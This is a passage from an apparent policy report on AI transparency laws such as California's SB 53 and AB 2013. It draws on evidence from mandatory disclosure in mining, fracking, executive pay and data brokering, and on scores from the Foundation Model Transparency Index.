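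A developer near SB 53's computing threshold could stay under it by training on slightly less data, but it might have ways to do so without giving up any capability. The law's definition doesn't mention computing used to generate synthetic training data with another model, whereas a recital to the EU's AI Act says this should count. SB 53 also doesn't count the computing a model uses to answer questions, so a developer could train a smaller model and have it use more computing on each answer. Better training methods will bring powerful models under the threshold even if no one is trying to avoid the law.

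A developer could also keep its reported revenue below a legal threshold by letting an independent cloud company sell its model. If customers pay the cloud company $800 million and it passes on 25 percent, the developer may be able to report revenue of $200 million. Splitting itself into subsidiaries wouldn't work, because affiliates' revenue counts too. The developer could also delay a large contract until January. In the executive survey, 40 percent said that their company might book revenue a quarter early if the rules allowed either date, and companies could use the same flexibility to book revenue later.

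The revenue test also misses some companies that aren't trying to avoid it. It uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. A well-funded laboratory with no product could spend billions of dollars on training and never count as large.

The securities evidence suggests that few developers would limit their growth to stay exempt. Companies far above a threshold don't try to get below it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are far above $500 million in revenue. For a company just below that threshold, writing a safety framework would cost much less than turning away customers, although the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028 makes exemption more valuable. Developers are more likely to make inexpensive adjustments, such as leaving some computing out of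 the total or routing sales through a partner, much as some small companies reclassified their shares. This inference assumes that AI developers will weigh costs as public companies did.

Keeping a model just under a computing threshold would also be hard to detect from public information. Every 10-K states the company's public float, which is how researchers found the cluster of companies just below $75 million. SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report to state how much computing a model used, and a developer that believes it is under the threshold doesn't have to publish a report. The EU's technical documentation does include training computation, so the AI Office could ask providers for it and look for models trained with just under 10^25 floating-point operations.

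## When mandatory disclosure changed what companies did

Lawmakers usually hope that a company will behave better once it has to publish its record, but a company may instead shrink to escape the rule. Economists call both responses real effects, to distinguish them from changes in what a company says or in its share price. Companies change for many reasons, so the best evidence comes from natural experiments, which compare companies that a new rule covered with similar companies that it did not. In some of these, companies caused less harm after a disclosure rule took effect. In others, little improved, or companies found ways to look better without improving their conduct.

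### Mine safety

An explosion at West Virginia's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners in April 2010. The mine had received more than 600 safety citations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. A West Virginia senator responded by adding a provision to the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law Congress was then drafting. The provision requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety citations and injuries in their 10-Ks and 10-Qs, and to file an 8-K whenever they receive an "imminent danger order", which signals an especially serious breach.

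Mine owners, including private ones, already reported all of this information to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, which posted it online. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared changes in safety at mines owned by SEC-registered companies with changes at other mines. The comparison could therefore isolate the effect of repeating public information in a financial report.

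Suppose injuries per thousand workers fell from 40 to 33 a year at the SEC-registered companies' mines and from 40 to 38 at the other mines. Better equipment or stricter inspections could explain the fall to 38, because they would have affected both groups. The researchers would attribute the remaining difference between 38 and 33, about 13 percent, to the rule.

The study's actual estimate for the fall in injuries was also 13 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* Citations fell by about 11 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent. An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, estimated that citations and injuries each fell by about 10 percent. Companies report their own injuries and might have started to report fewer, but inspectors issue the citations, so the similar fall in citations is reassuring. The study measured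 citations per hour of inspection, so less frequent inspections can't explain that fall.

For a mine with 1,000 workers and 40 injuries a year, these estimates imply about five fewer injuries and the loss of about nine workers' output. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the injuries are. Some of the improvement may have come from closures, since SEC-registered companies were more likely than others to shut dangerous mines. If private mines then produced more coal, injuries across the industry would have fallen less. The legal commentator Karen Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, objects that the rule can't fully achieve mine safety while it exempts private owners.

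Christensen and colleagues think investors' greater awareness is a likely explanation for the improvement. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company disclosed an imminent danger order in an 8-K as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. Funds dedicated to socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly. According to Chicago Booth, the median share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse when it appeared in an 8-K as well as on the website. The earlier draft reported a different measure, an average loss of 0.39 percent around the 8-K. Investors may not be the whole explanation, because executives who have to sign a report listing their mines' violations may pay more attention to safety even if no investors sell their shares.

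*Identification and generalizability in accounting research* (Glaeser and Guay, 2017) discusses how far the mine-safety result helps to show where and when required SEC filings spread information more widely. Mine safety had some unusual advantages. Government inspectors had already produced much of the data, using the same rules at every mine, and a recent disaster had drawn attention to the subject.

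Like the mine agency's website, an AI developer's system card is public, but few investors are likely to read it. Repeating its contents in a 10-K might therefore draw more attention to them. But an AI developer would mostly be repeating its own findings, whereas the mining companies were repeating those of an inspector.

### The 1964 extension of securities disclosure

Until 1964, companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange, were exempt from some or all of the disclosure rules for listed companies. Congress then required the larger ones to register with the SEC, file regular financial reports, send shareholders detailed proxy statements, and report insiders' holdings and trades. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) compared 240 companies that were likely to come under all four requirements for the first time with exchange-listed companies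 of similar size and valuation, which were already subject to them.

From January 1963 to November 1965, while Congress considered and passed the law and companies began to comply, the newly covered companies' shares returned between 11.5 and 22.1 percent more than the comparison group's. The extra returns stopped once the law was in place. Shares also gained about 3.5 percent in the ten weeks around the news that a company had complied. Those weeks differed from company to company, so a general rise in over-the-counter shares can't explain the gain.

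Greenstone and colleagues concluded that the law made managers pay more attention to shareholders' interests. The affected companies' operating performance also improved relative to others, which comes closer to showing that conduct changed. But Leuz and Wysocki note that better information could have had similar effects by making it cheaper for companies to raise money. Shareholders' gains may also have come at managers' expense, for example if managers gave up perks.

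Battalio and colleagues, whose work Leuz and Wysocki review, doubt that the 1964 law raised share prices. A dealers' association already required most of these companies to send shareholders certified accounts every year. If the law had added valuable protections, over-the-counter companies should have gained less from moving to the New York Stock Exchange after it passed. But investors reacted to announcements of such moves in much the same way before and after 1964. Leuz and Wysocki reply that the law could still have mattered if the SEC's rules were stricter or better enforced than the association's. Either way, any benefit went to the companies' own shareholders, so we can learn little from this case about whether disclosure protects outsiders.

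### Fracking and carbon emissions

Fracking is a better comparison for AI because, in both cases, most of the people who may be harmed don't own shares in the companies responsible. Operators pump fluid into deep rock to release oil and gas, and the wells also bring up toxic wastewater. Federal law barely regulated fracking, but from about 2010 many states required companies to disclose where each new well was, who operated it and which chemicals the fluid contained.

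In *Internalizing Externalities*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) tested whether state disclosure rules for fracking improved water quality. They combined data on 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 measurements of surface water from 2006 to 2019. They tracked four salts common in fracking wastewater rather than relying on companies' own reports. States adopted their rules at different times, so the researchers could compare watersheds that had fracking with nearby ones that didn't, before and after each rule.

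Concentrations of four salts fell by 9 to 14 percent after the rules took effect, although the fall in one of them, bromide, was generally not statistically significant. The abstract of another version, *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), gives a range of 9 to 17 percent. Salt levels did not fall significantly in watersheds that had only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover. A slowdown in economic activity might also have reduced other kinds of pollution, but those did not fall.

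Salt levels typically spike three to six months after drilling starts, when a well produces large amounts of wastewater. These spikes shrank by 22 percent after disclosure became mandatory, and spills and leaks became less likely. Companies drilled slightly fewer new wells, but production from the wells they did drill didn't change. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from more careful work.

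Public pressure seems to have been the main reason. Soon after the rules took effect, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental effects, local anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group, and in areas where publicly traded companies owned more of the wells. Counties with newspapers may differ from other counties in ways that also affect pollution, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result. But water quality improved further when FracFocus, the central website for the disclosures, became easier to use.

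Residents could seldom trace pollution in a stream to a particular company, but knowing who was drilling nearby, and with what chemicals, seems to have been enough for them to organize. This is encouraging for AI disclosure, since nobody could easily trace a general increase in AI risk to one developer either. But people near a well know the danger is close to home, and they can protest at the site and press local officials for a ban. The possible victims of an AI catastrophe could live anywhere, so much of the pressure would have to come from national journalists and nonprofits.

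Carbon reporting rules have had similar effects. In 2010 the United States required thousands of industrial facilities to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Tomar found that facilities whose emissions had been largely unknown to outsiders cut those emissions by 7.9 percent. They probably did so because managers could now see how their facilities compared with others. Downar and colleagues found that companies covered by a British reporting rule reduced emissions by 14 to 18 percent more than companies it didn't cover. The covered companies' production costs rose by 9 percent, but higher sales largely made up for this. Bonetti and colleagues note that research on carbon reporting provides little evidence on why companies responded.

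### Executive pay

Managers can also use competitors' disclosures for their own benefit. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required companies to publish their top executives' pay at a time when the Depression had made high pay unpopular. Mas (2016), in *Does Disclosure affect CEO Pay Setting?*, found that disclosure did not broadly reduce chief executives' pay. If anything, their average pay rose relative to that of other high earners, and the differences between chief executives narrowed. According to The San Juan Daily Star's *Does it help to know what CEOs earn?*, this was mostly because lower-paid executives pushed for raises after discovering that their peers earned more.

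A later study, *Does Enhanced Disclosure Curb CEO Pay?* by Babenko, Bennett and Wang, reached the opposite conclusion. The SEC moved companies onto EDGAR in stages between 1993 and 1996. Before then, investors had to rely on mailed reports, news coverage or one of a few public reading rooms. The study found that after a company's filings went online, the media wrote more about its executive pay, and its chief executive's total pay fell by 7 to 10 percent. The cuts were mostly to pay in shares and options, so they also weakened executives' incentive to raise the share price. But when the SEC required companies to explain executive pay in more detail in 2006, pay at the companies covered rose relative to others.

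The 1934 and EDGAR findings conflict less than they appear to. Mas found that pay became more equal after the 1934 mandate, and Babenko and colleagues found that the largest cuts after EDGAR were among the highest-paid executives. Disclosure may have raised pay at the bottom when its main users were executives, and lowered pay at the top when they were journalists.

AI developers will read each other's safety frameworks too. A safety team could cite a competitor's stricter policy to argue for more testing, while a product team could cite a weaker one to argue that the company already does more than enough. Disclosure might therefore make developers' practices more alike without making them safer.

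### Conflict minerals

The section of Dodd-Frank just before the mine-safety provision was much less successful. It requires companies to report whether their products contain certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbors, where sales of those minerals had helped fund armed conflict. Congress hoped publicity would push companies to check their suppliers and cut off the armed groups' income.

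The public was interested in the SEC's proposed rule. The agency received more than 700 comment letters, and 62 percent came from the general public and humanitarian organizations that supported the rule's aim. But most companies reported that they couldn't trace their supplies, so customers and campaigners could not tell which companies bought minerals from armed groups and which simply didn't know where their minerals came from.

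A mining company can count its citations because an inspector has recorded them, but an electronics company tracing its minerals may be many steps removed from the mine and depend on what each supplier knows. Some AI disclosures also rest on uncertain information. A developer can honestly report its assessment of the risk of losing control of a model, but there is no agreed way to measure that risk.

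### Side effects

Companies and professionals can also improve a published number without improving what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 people a year. Ninety have a 1 percent risk of dying, and ten are much sicker, with a 20 percent risk. The surgeon's expected death rate is 2.9 percent. If the surgeon refuses to operate on the ten sickest patients, the rate falls to 1 percent, even though the surgeon is no more skilled and ten people have lost the chance of an operation.

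Leuz and Wysocki cite research by Dranove and colleagues suggesting that hospital report cards can lead doctors and hospitals to turn away high-risk patients. Publishers of report cards can reduce the problem by adjusting death rates for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon may still notice signs of risk that the adjustment misses.

Restaurant hygiene grades have worked better. Los Angeles County introduced a rule in 1997 requiring restaurants to display their inspection grades in the window. Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants explained only part of the fall in illness, so restaurants probably became cleaner. A restaurant has more control over the state of its kitchen than a surgeon has over results that depend partly on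 the patients.

A simple count of AI incidents would have the same flaw as an unadjusted death rate. A developer with more users will usually have more incidents, and one with better monitoring will find more of them. A regulator could adjust for use fairly easily, but adjusting for monitoring is harder. A developer could also reduce its count by looking for incidents less carefully.

Disclosure can also shift effort towards whatever the report measures. Lu, whose work Leuz and Wysocki also review, found that when a product's quality has several aspects, companies invest more in the ones they must disclose and less in the rest. If developers had to publish results only for biological and cyber risks, they might spend less on studying how their models behave in internal use.

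Mandatory disclosure can also shift harmful activity to companies the rules don't cover. The EU and Canada required oil, gas and mining companies to disclose what they pay foreign governments for extraction rights, partly to discourage corruption. Rauter found that the covered companies then paid more for these rights but invested less and obtained fewer licenses, while companies outside the rules took over some of the investment.

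Official disclosures can discourage outsiders from doing their own research. Managers learn from share prices, which reflect what investors have found out about a company's prospects. *More is Less* measured how strongly companies' investment responded to the ratio of their market value to the cost of replacing their assets. After a company's filings went onto EDGAR, this response weakened by 36.9 percent. A rise in the ratio that would once have led a company to invest another $10 million would now lead it to invest about $6.3 million more. The study's preferred explanation is that investors relied more on the filings and gathered less information of their own, so managers had less to learn from the price.

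Something similar could happen with AI if journalists and researchers relied on developers' test results and ran fewer tests themselves. This would be a serious loss because outside evaluators are already scarce.

### Enforcement

Two EU directives, one against market abuse and one on company transparency, provide some of the best evidence on enforcement. They mostly tightened and harmonized existing rules (Leuz 2011, summarizing the research in *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*). Member states adopted them at different times, often because of their legislative procedures rather than stock market conditions. The published version of the research, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2016), used these differences in timing to estimate the directives' effects.

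Market liquidity, meaning how easily and cheaply investors can trade, improved by roughly 10 percent. The improvement was larger in countries that implemented the directives more strictly and in those with a record of strong securities regulation. According to Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2014), the gap between countries with stronger and weaker regulation widened even though their rules had become more alike. Liquidity is a market outcome, not a change in what companies do, but the study is good evidence that the same rule can have very different effects depending on who enforces it.

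Many companies ignore disclosure rules when nobody checks. US companies must report certain environmental penalties in their SEC filings. Peters and Romi compared the filings with the Environmental Protection Agency's records of the penalties and found a non-compliance rate of 72 percent.

Private groups can sometimes check whether companies comply. British companies had to list their subsidiaries, but some did not. Leuz and Wysocki describe research by Dyreng and colleagues on a nonprofit that first pressed these companies to publish complete lists, then used the lists to shame those with subsidiaries in tax havens. The targeted companies later reported higher effective tax rates. This worked because the law already required complete lists, so the nonprofit could point to a clear violation. It would have a harder time challenging a safety framework that covers all ten of SB 53's topics,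 but some only vaguely.

### What the successful rules had in common

Disclosure seems most likely to change conduct when readers can compare companies, some of those readers have power over the companies, a bad result harms the company, and someone enforces the rule. The cases fit this pattern fairly well.

| Disclosure | What readers could compare | Who could act on it | Cost of a bad result | What happened |
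|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records | Citations and injuries, recorded in the same way for each mine | Investors | Lower share price and lost investors | Fewer citations and injuries |
| Fracking wells | Each well's location, operator and chemicals | Residents, newspapers, campaigners | Protests and the threat of a ban | Less salt in rivers and streams |
| Restaurant grades | An inspector's grade | Diners | Lost customers | Better hygiene and less food poisoning |
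| Carbon emissions | Amount emitted | Managers, and possibly investors and customers | Looking worse than competitors | Lower emissions |
| Conflict minerals | Very little, because most companies couldn't trace their supplies | Customers and campaigners | Bad publicity, but hard to aim at the right company | Few answers about where minerals came from |
| Executive pay from 1934 | Pay in dollars | Executives, as well as shareholders | Little, and a gain for lower-paid executives | No general fall in pay |
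| Hospital report cards | Death rates, which depend partly on how sick patients are | Patients and the doctors who refer them | Lost patients and reputation | A reason to avoid the sickest patients |

The list is still an after-the-fact interpretation of a few cases, and no study has tested all four conditions together. The evidence is strongest for readers with power and for enforcement, because the fracking and EU studies found that similar rules had different effects in different places. The case for a comparable measure relies more on contrasts between unrelated rules, and it has exceptions. Fracking disclosures did not rank companies by how much they polluted. In 2008 two Chinese stock exchanges required some companies to publish broad reports on their social responsibility, which are closer to safety frameworks than injury counts are. Chen and colleagues found that industrial water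 pollution and sulfur dioxide emissions fell in cities with more of the covered companies, although those companies also became less profitable.

AI disclosures are weakest on comparability. SB 53 lets each developer define its own dangerous capabilities and choose its own tests, and developers often publish benchmark results without the settings needed to repeat them. Severe accidents are also too rare to produce anything like an injury rate. Counts of minor incidents might be a partial substitute, but only if every developer used the same definitions and someone checked how thoroughly each one looked for incidents.

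Several groups read AI disclosures, but they have limited power over developers. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, but SB 53 does not let it block a model or order a new safeguard. Large business customers could refuse to buy from a developer whose reports worried them, but they would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Journalists and campaigners have the same interest in AI disclosures as they had in fracking disclosures, but AI disclosures lack the local audience that fracking disclosures had.

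SB 53 caps the civil penalty for breaking its rules at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer large enough to have the heavier duties. The law does not penalize a developer for reporting a bad result, so any harm to the developer from reporting one would have to come from customers, investors or bad publicity. A developer might well lose less money by accepting some criticism than by delaying a release.

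Enforcement will probably differ from state to state, even though the laws are very similar. New York has assigned enforcement to its financial regulator, and Illinois will require outside audits. California's attorney general can sue over violations, but the office that receives the reports works mainly on emergency preparedness. If the European pattern applies, New York's law may change more than California's. None of the three states employs inspectors to test models the way mine inspectors examine mines, so even a diligent regulator will start from what the developer has written.

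### How little causal evidence there is

Leuz and Wysocki warned in 2015 that evidence on the causal effects of disclosure rules was "still relatively rare". They found that researchers could not reliably quantify either the costs or the benefits of most rules. The founding securities laws, for example, covered every company on an exchange at about the same time, in the middle of the Depression, so researchers have no unaffected group of listed companies for comparison.

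The evidence has improved since then. The fracking study in particular measures harm to outsiders, which Leuz and Wysocki had identified as a major gap in the research. But most of the successful rules targeted one specific harm, and lawmakers often wrote them to change conduct. A broad duty to describe ten kinds of safety practice may not work the same way.

Leuz and Wysocki suggested that lawmakers make rules easier to evaluate by introducing them in stages or applying them above a threshold. The state AI laws appear to do both, but this will help less than it should. Their duties start in different years, but the same few developers operate in all three states, and a developer is unlikely to test a model more carefully for users in California than for users in New York. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold separates large developers from small ones, but too few companies are near it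 for a useful comparison.

Companies may also change their behavior before a law takes effect. The EU required large companies to report on their social and environmental performance from 2017, and Fiechter and colleagues found that companies began to do more in these areas before the rule came into force. Several AI developers published safety frameworks years before SB 53, some of them perhaps because they expected a law. A researcher who compared 2025 with 2026, the year SB 53 took effect, would miss any of these earlier changes.

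Researchers would also need a measure of conduct that doesn't come from the disclosures, like the salt measurements used to study fracking. Transparency scores measure what developers publish, not how safely they act. Better measures might include how long outside evaluators get to test a model before release, how many staff work on safety, or how often a developer delays a model because of a test result. Developers hold most of this information, and few publish it regularly.

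## How AI developers score on transparency and compliance

Outsiders rarely see how carefully an AI developer tests its models, but they can count what it publishes. A group of university researchers has scored developers this way since 2023, and others have begun to check the documents that newer rules call for. Most of this evidence comes from voluntary disclosure. The best evidence so far on a mandate whose compliance a state barely checks comes from another California industry, the companies that buy and sell personal data.

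### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company a score out of 100 for what it discloses about its flagship model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover its use after release.

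A company earns a point by publishing the specific item covered by an indicator, such as the amount of computing used in the final training run. It can sometimes earn the point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. Two researchers score every indicator independently, then discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed 89 percent of the time before discussion.

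Companies can then reply. In 2025 they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each. This raised the average score by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It covers models that were flagships in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and Llama 4, so it can serve as a baseline for SB 53 but not as a test of it.

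### Why the average fell

The average score on the Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the latest result as a decline in transparency, but the set of companies scored also changed. Four newcomers scored poorly: DeepSeek received 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Five companies from the 2024 edition were missing. It is fairer to compare the scores of the nine companies that appear in both editions.

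| Companies included | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine scored in both years, in 2024 | 55 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 41 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from the change of companies. The other six reflect both less disclosure and harder indicators, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and adapted 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

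All nine companies wrote their own reports for the 2024 edition, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, so the researchers searched for their public information instead. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 in 2025, and the others averaged 25. Part of that gap reflects information that only the company could supply. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. On six indicators that anyone could check from public material, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

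Some companies clearly disclosed less. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Both disclosures were among the nine indicators that had not changed. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, although it wrote its own report both times. Stricter indicators can't easily explain a drop that large, since the median change among the nine companies was a six-point drop. Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret, because its flagship changed from a model anyone could download to a closed one.

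Wan and colleagues give examples of information that companies stopped disclosing, but they don't give each company's total score on the nine indicators that stayed the same. Those totals would show how much of the six-point fall was a real drop in disclosure, though nine indicators are a small sample.

### Scores on risks and safeguards

The overall score is a poor guide to what a developer discloses about safety. Only ten indicators directly cover a model's risks and its built-in safeguards, and developers rank quite differently on those ten than they do overall.

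| Company | Overall score out of 100 | Points for risks and safeguards out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |

OpenAI scored less than half as much as Writer overall but disclosed more about risks. Most of the points it lost were in other areas, including every point for computing power and for the properties of its training data. Only four of the 13 companies published the results of a risk evaluation when they released their model, and only IBM gave outsiders enough information to repeat one.

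IBM and Writer may also have had less to lose by being open. They were the only companies to publish what a model had cost to build, about $10 million for IBM and $7 million to $8 million for Writer, far less than the largest developers spend. Google declined to say how much computing it had used because the figure could help competitors. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing for the models thought to have used the most. A law that applies above a computing threshold covers these developers.

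### Whether scoring changes conduct

The Index has changed what companies publish. In 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, IBM wrote almost all its answers in the format of the examples the researchers supplied. But these gains can disappear. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and left them out in 2025.

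Companies can also stop cooperating. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent. The researchers scored six of the others anyway, but ten companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, received no score. Readers who see xAI's score of 14 may not notice that Microsoft is missing, so a company that expects a low score has a reason to decline and hope the researchers leave it out.

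It is much less clear that scoring makes companies behave better. A few indicators do reward conduct. For example, a company can't describe its reward program for people who report flaws unless it has one. But most indicators give credit for the description alone. Eight of the 13 companies now explain how they protect their model weights from theft, and some did so for the first time because of the Index, but this doesn't show that the weights are safer. Almost every major developer has been in the Index at some point, so researchers also have few unscored companies for comparison.

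Customers may have more influence on disclosure than the ranking does. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers can ask about training data before they sign a contract, and they bear some of the risk if the model fails. This fits the evidence from financial disclosure that readers need some power over the company. But four companies are too few to confirm this, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

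### Model cards and vendors' fact sheets

Developers left similar gaps in earlier documents. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published a study of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, where both companies and hobbyists share models. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none. Downloads of those models rose somewhat afterwards, so good documentation may increase downloads a little.

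Sellers' answers to a buyer's questions are a stronger test. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks companies selling AI systems to answer 23 open-ended questions on a public fact sheet. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed fact sheets on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them.

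The companies were best at explaining what their products were for. On training data, 22 of the 39 received the lowest score, often for phrases that would fit almost any product, such as "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet". Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. None of the reported results came from a publicly available dataset, so a city could not compare products.

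These readers could refuse a purchase, and they still got little useful information. The coalition publishes the fact sheets in a searchable registry, and several sellers told the interviewers that they saw the sheets as a chance to advertise. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that the answers are complete, so a company can pass by writing something in every box. A regulator that only checked whether a company had addressed SB 53's ten topics would have the same problem.

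Some officials learned more by using the fact sheet to start a conversation with companies. One described a company that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship". Confidential follow-up questions could help an AI regulator in the same way, but the public would not see the answers.

### Three gaps in data-transparency law

Passing a law doesn't necessarily solve these problems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) identifies three mistaken assumptions behind laws such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

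Lawmakers may require information that doesn't serve their purpose. AB 2013 makes developers state whether their datasets include copyrighted material, but a novelist wants to know whether they include a particular novel. Finding out would take some way of searching the data, which no current law requires. Lawmakers also made the bill vaguer after industry groups objected. They replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and accepted a general range for the number of data points.

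Another assumption is that companies will comply. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect California's attorney general to enforce it under a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books could face a far more expensive lawsuit from their authors, so breaking the disclosure law may be cheaper than obeying it fully.

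Lastly, lawmakers may be wrong to assume that disclosure will change what companies do. Customers can't punish a developer for its data if every competitor trained on much the same material. Companies can also protect themselves by disclosing too much. After American food companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because declaring sesame was less likely to bring a penalty than omitting it.

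The first AB 2013 postings have some of these weaknesses. Shen and colleagues compared three of them soon after the law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI posted a short, general description of its sources, such as public data and data from partners. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, saying that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. That is almost certainly true, but an author learns nothing from it. Anthropic posted the most detailed document of the three and tried to address every item in the law.

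All three companies published something, but Shen and colleagues judged none of the postings specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. The differences between the postings suggest that the law largely lets developers decide how much detail to give. xAI instead sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

### Early evidence under SB 53 and the EU Code

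Much of the published commentary on SB 53 addresses the text of the law rather than what developers have filed under it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions" and that verified compliance is what matters. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments. It predicts that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

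Those objections describe the law fairly, but they aren't evidence of how developers have responded to it. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the law gives a private right to sue only to whistleblowers. Only the attorney general can therefore sue over a missing or misleading framework. A missing framework is an obvious violation, but a vague one may not be, so large developers have good reason to publish a framework but less reason to make it informative.

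The number of frameworks is a poor measure of SB 53's effect because companies were already publishing them before the law took effect in January 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. A better measure would be whether developers added detail to their existing frameworks, as the law firm ZwillGen expected some would need to. Zhu's comparison of frameworks included too few revisions made under the law to show its effect.

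In the Index, companies that had signed at least part of the EU's Code of Practice scored 11 points higher on average than those that had not. Wan and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the Code, because it came out midway through their work and companies that were already more open may have been readier to sign. They do think the Code influenced the content of some documents. For example, Google added harmful manipulation, one of the systemic risks the Code names, to its safety framework.

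Official evidence will take longer, because California has not yet published its first annual summary of incidents and the European Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old. Ziosi and colleagues, in their Carnegie Endowment report, see SB 53 partly as a way to generate evidence for later laws, and say that California still needs to get better at evaluating models. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office is gaining some expertise, but two other contributors have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the state for the same few specialists.

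### What California's data brokers published

Data brokers collect and sell personal information about people they usually haven't dealt with. California's Delete Act of 2023 requires them to register with the state and publish how many privacy requests they received in the previous year, how many they granted, and how long they took to respond. The law covers five types of request, including those to delete personal data or stop selling it.

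Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, checked the websites of all 522 registered brokers before the deadline of July 1, 2025, and again at least 45 days after it. By the second check, only 9 percent had published figures for all five types of request, and 45 percent had published none. More brokers reported after the deadline than before, so the mandate had some effect. The 9 percent figure is strict because it excludes brokers that omitted even one type, but the two most common types still appeared on only 53 percent of the websites.

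Many of the published figures were hard to use. In 44 percent of cases the year was wrong or impossible to confirm, and in 7 percent the granted and denied requests did not add up to the total. When a broker left a box empty, the state agency's registry entered a zero, so readers could not tell a broker that had received no requests from one that had refused to answer. The theory of unraveling depends on readers noticing when a firm withholds information, which they could not do from these entries.

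The researchers then tried the request process at 250 brokers. They estimate that 43 percent of all registered brokers made it impossible to exercise every privacy right, and that 37 percent demanded proof of identity for requests where the law forbids it. One broker made the researchers solve eight puzzles in a row to prove they were human. Yet the brokers that published figures said they had granted more than 80 percent of most types of request.

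Both findings can be true. Suppose 1,000 people want a broker to delete their data, but 800 give up because the form is confusing. If the broker grants 180 of the 200 requests it receives, it can truthfully report a success rate of 90 percent, although only 18 percent of the people had their data deleted. An AI developer's count of safety incidents could mislead in the same way if staff or users found incidents hard to report.

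Frontier developers will probably do better than the brokers at publishing the basic documents, because there are only about a dozen of them, journalists follow them closely, and most had a safety framework before the law required one. Brokers that belonged to larger companies were also more likely to report. The brokers are a closer match for the companies covered by AB 2013, many of which are small and get little scrutiny. AB 2013 also has no register of these companies, and Gueorguieva and colleagues could calculate a compliance rate only because brokers had to register with the state. The poor quality of the brokers' figures is a more serious concern for the AI laws, because public attention doesn't make a company's figures consistent or comparable.

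### Missing, false and selective information

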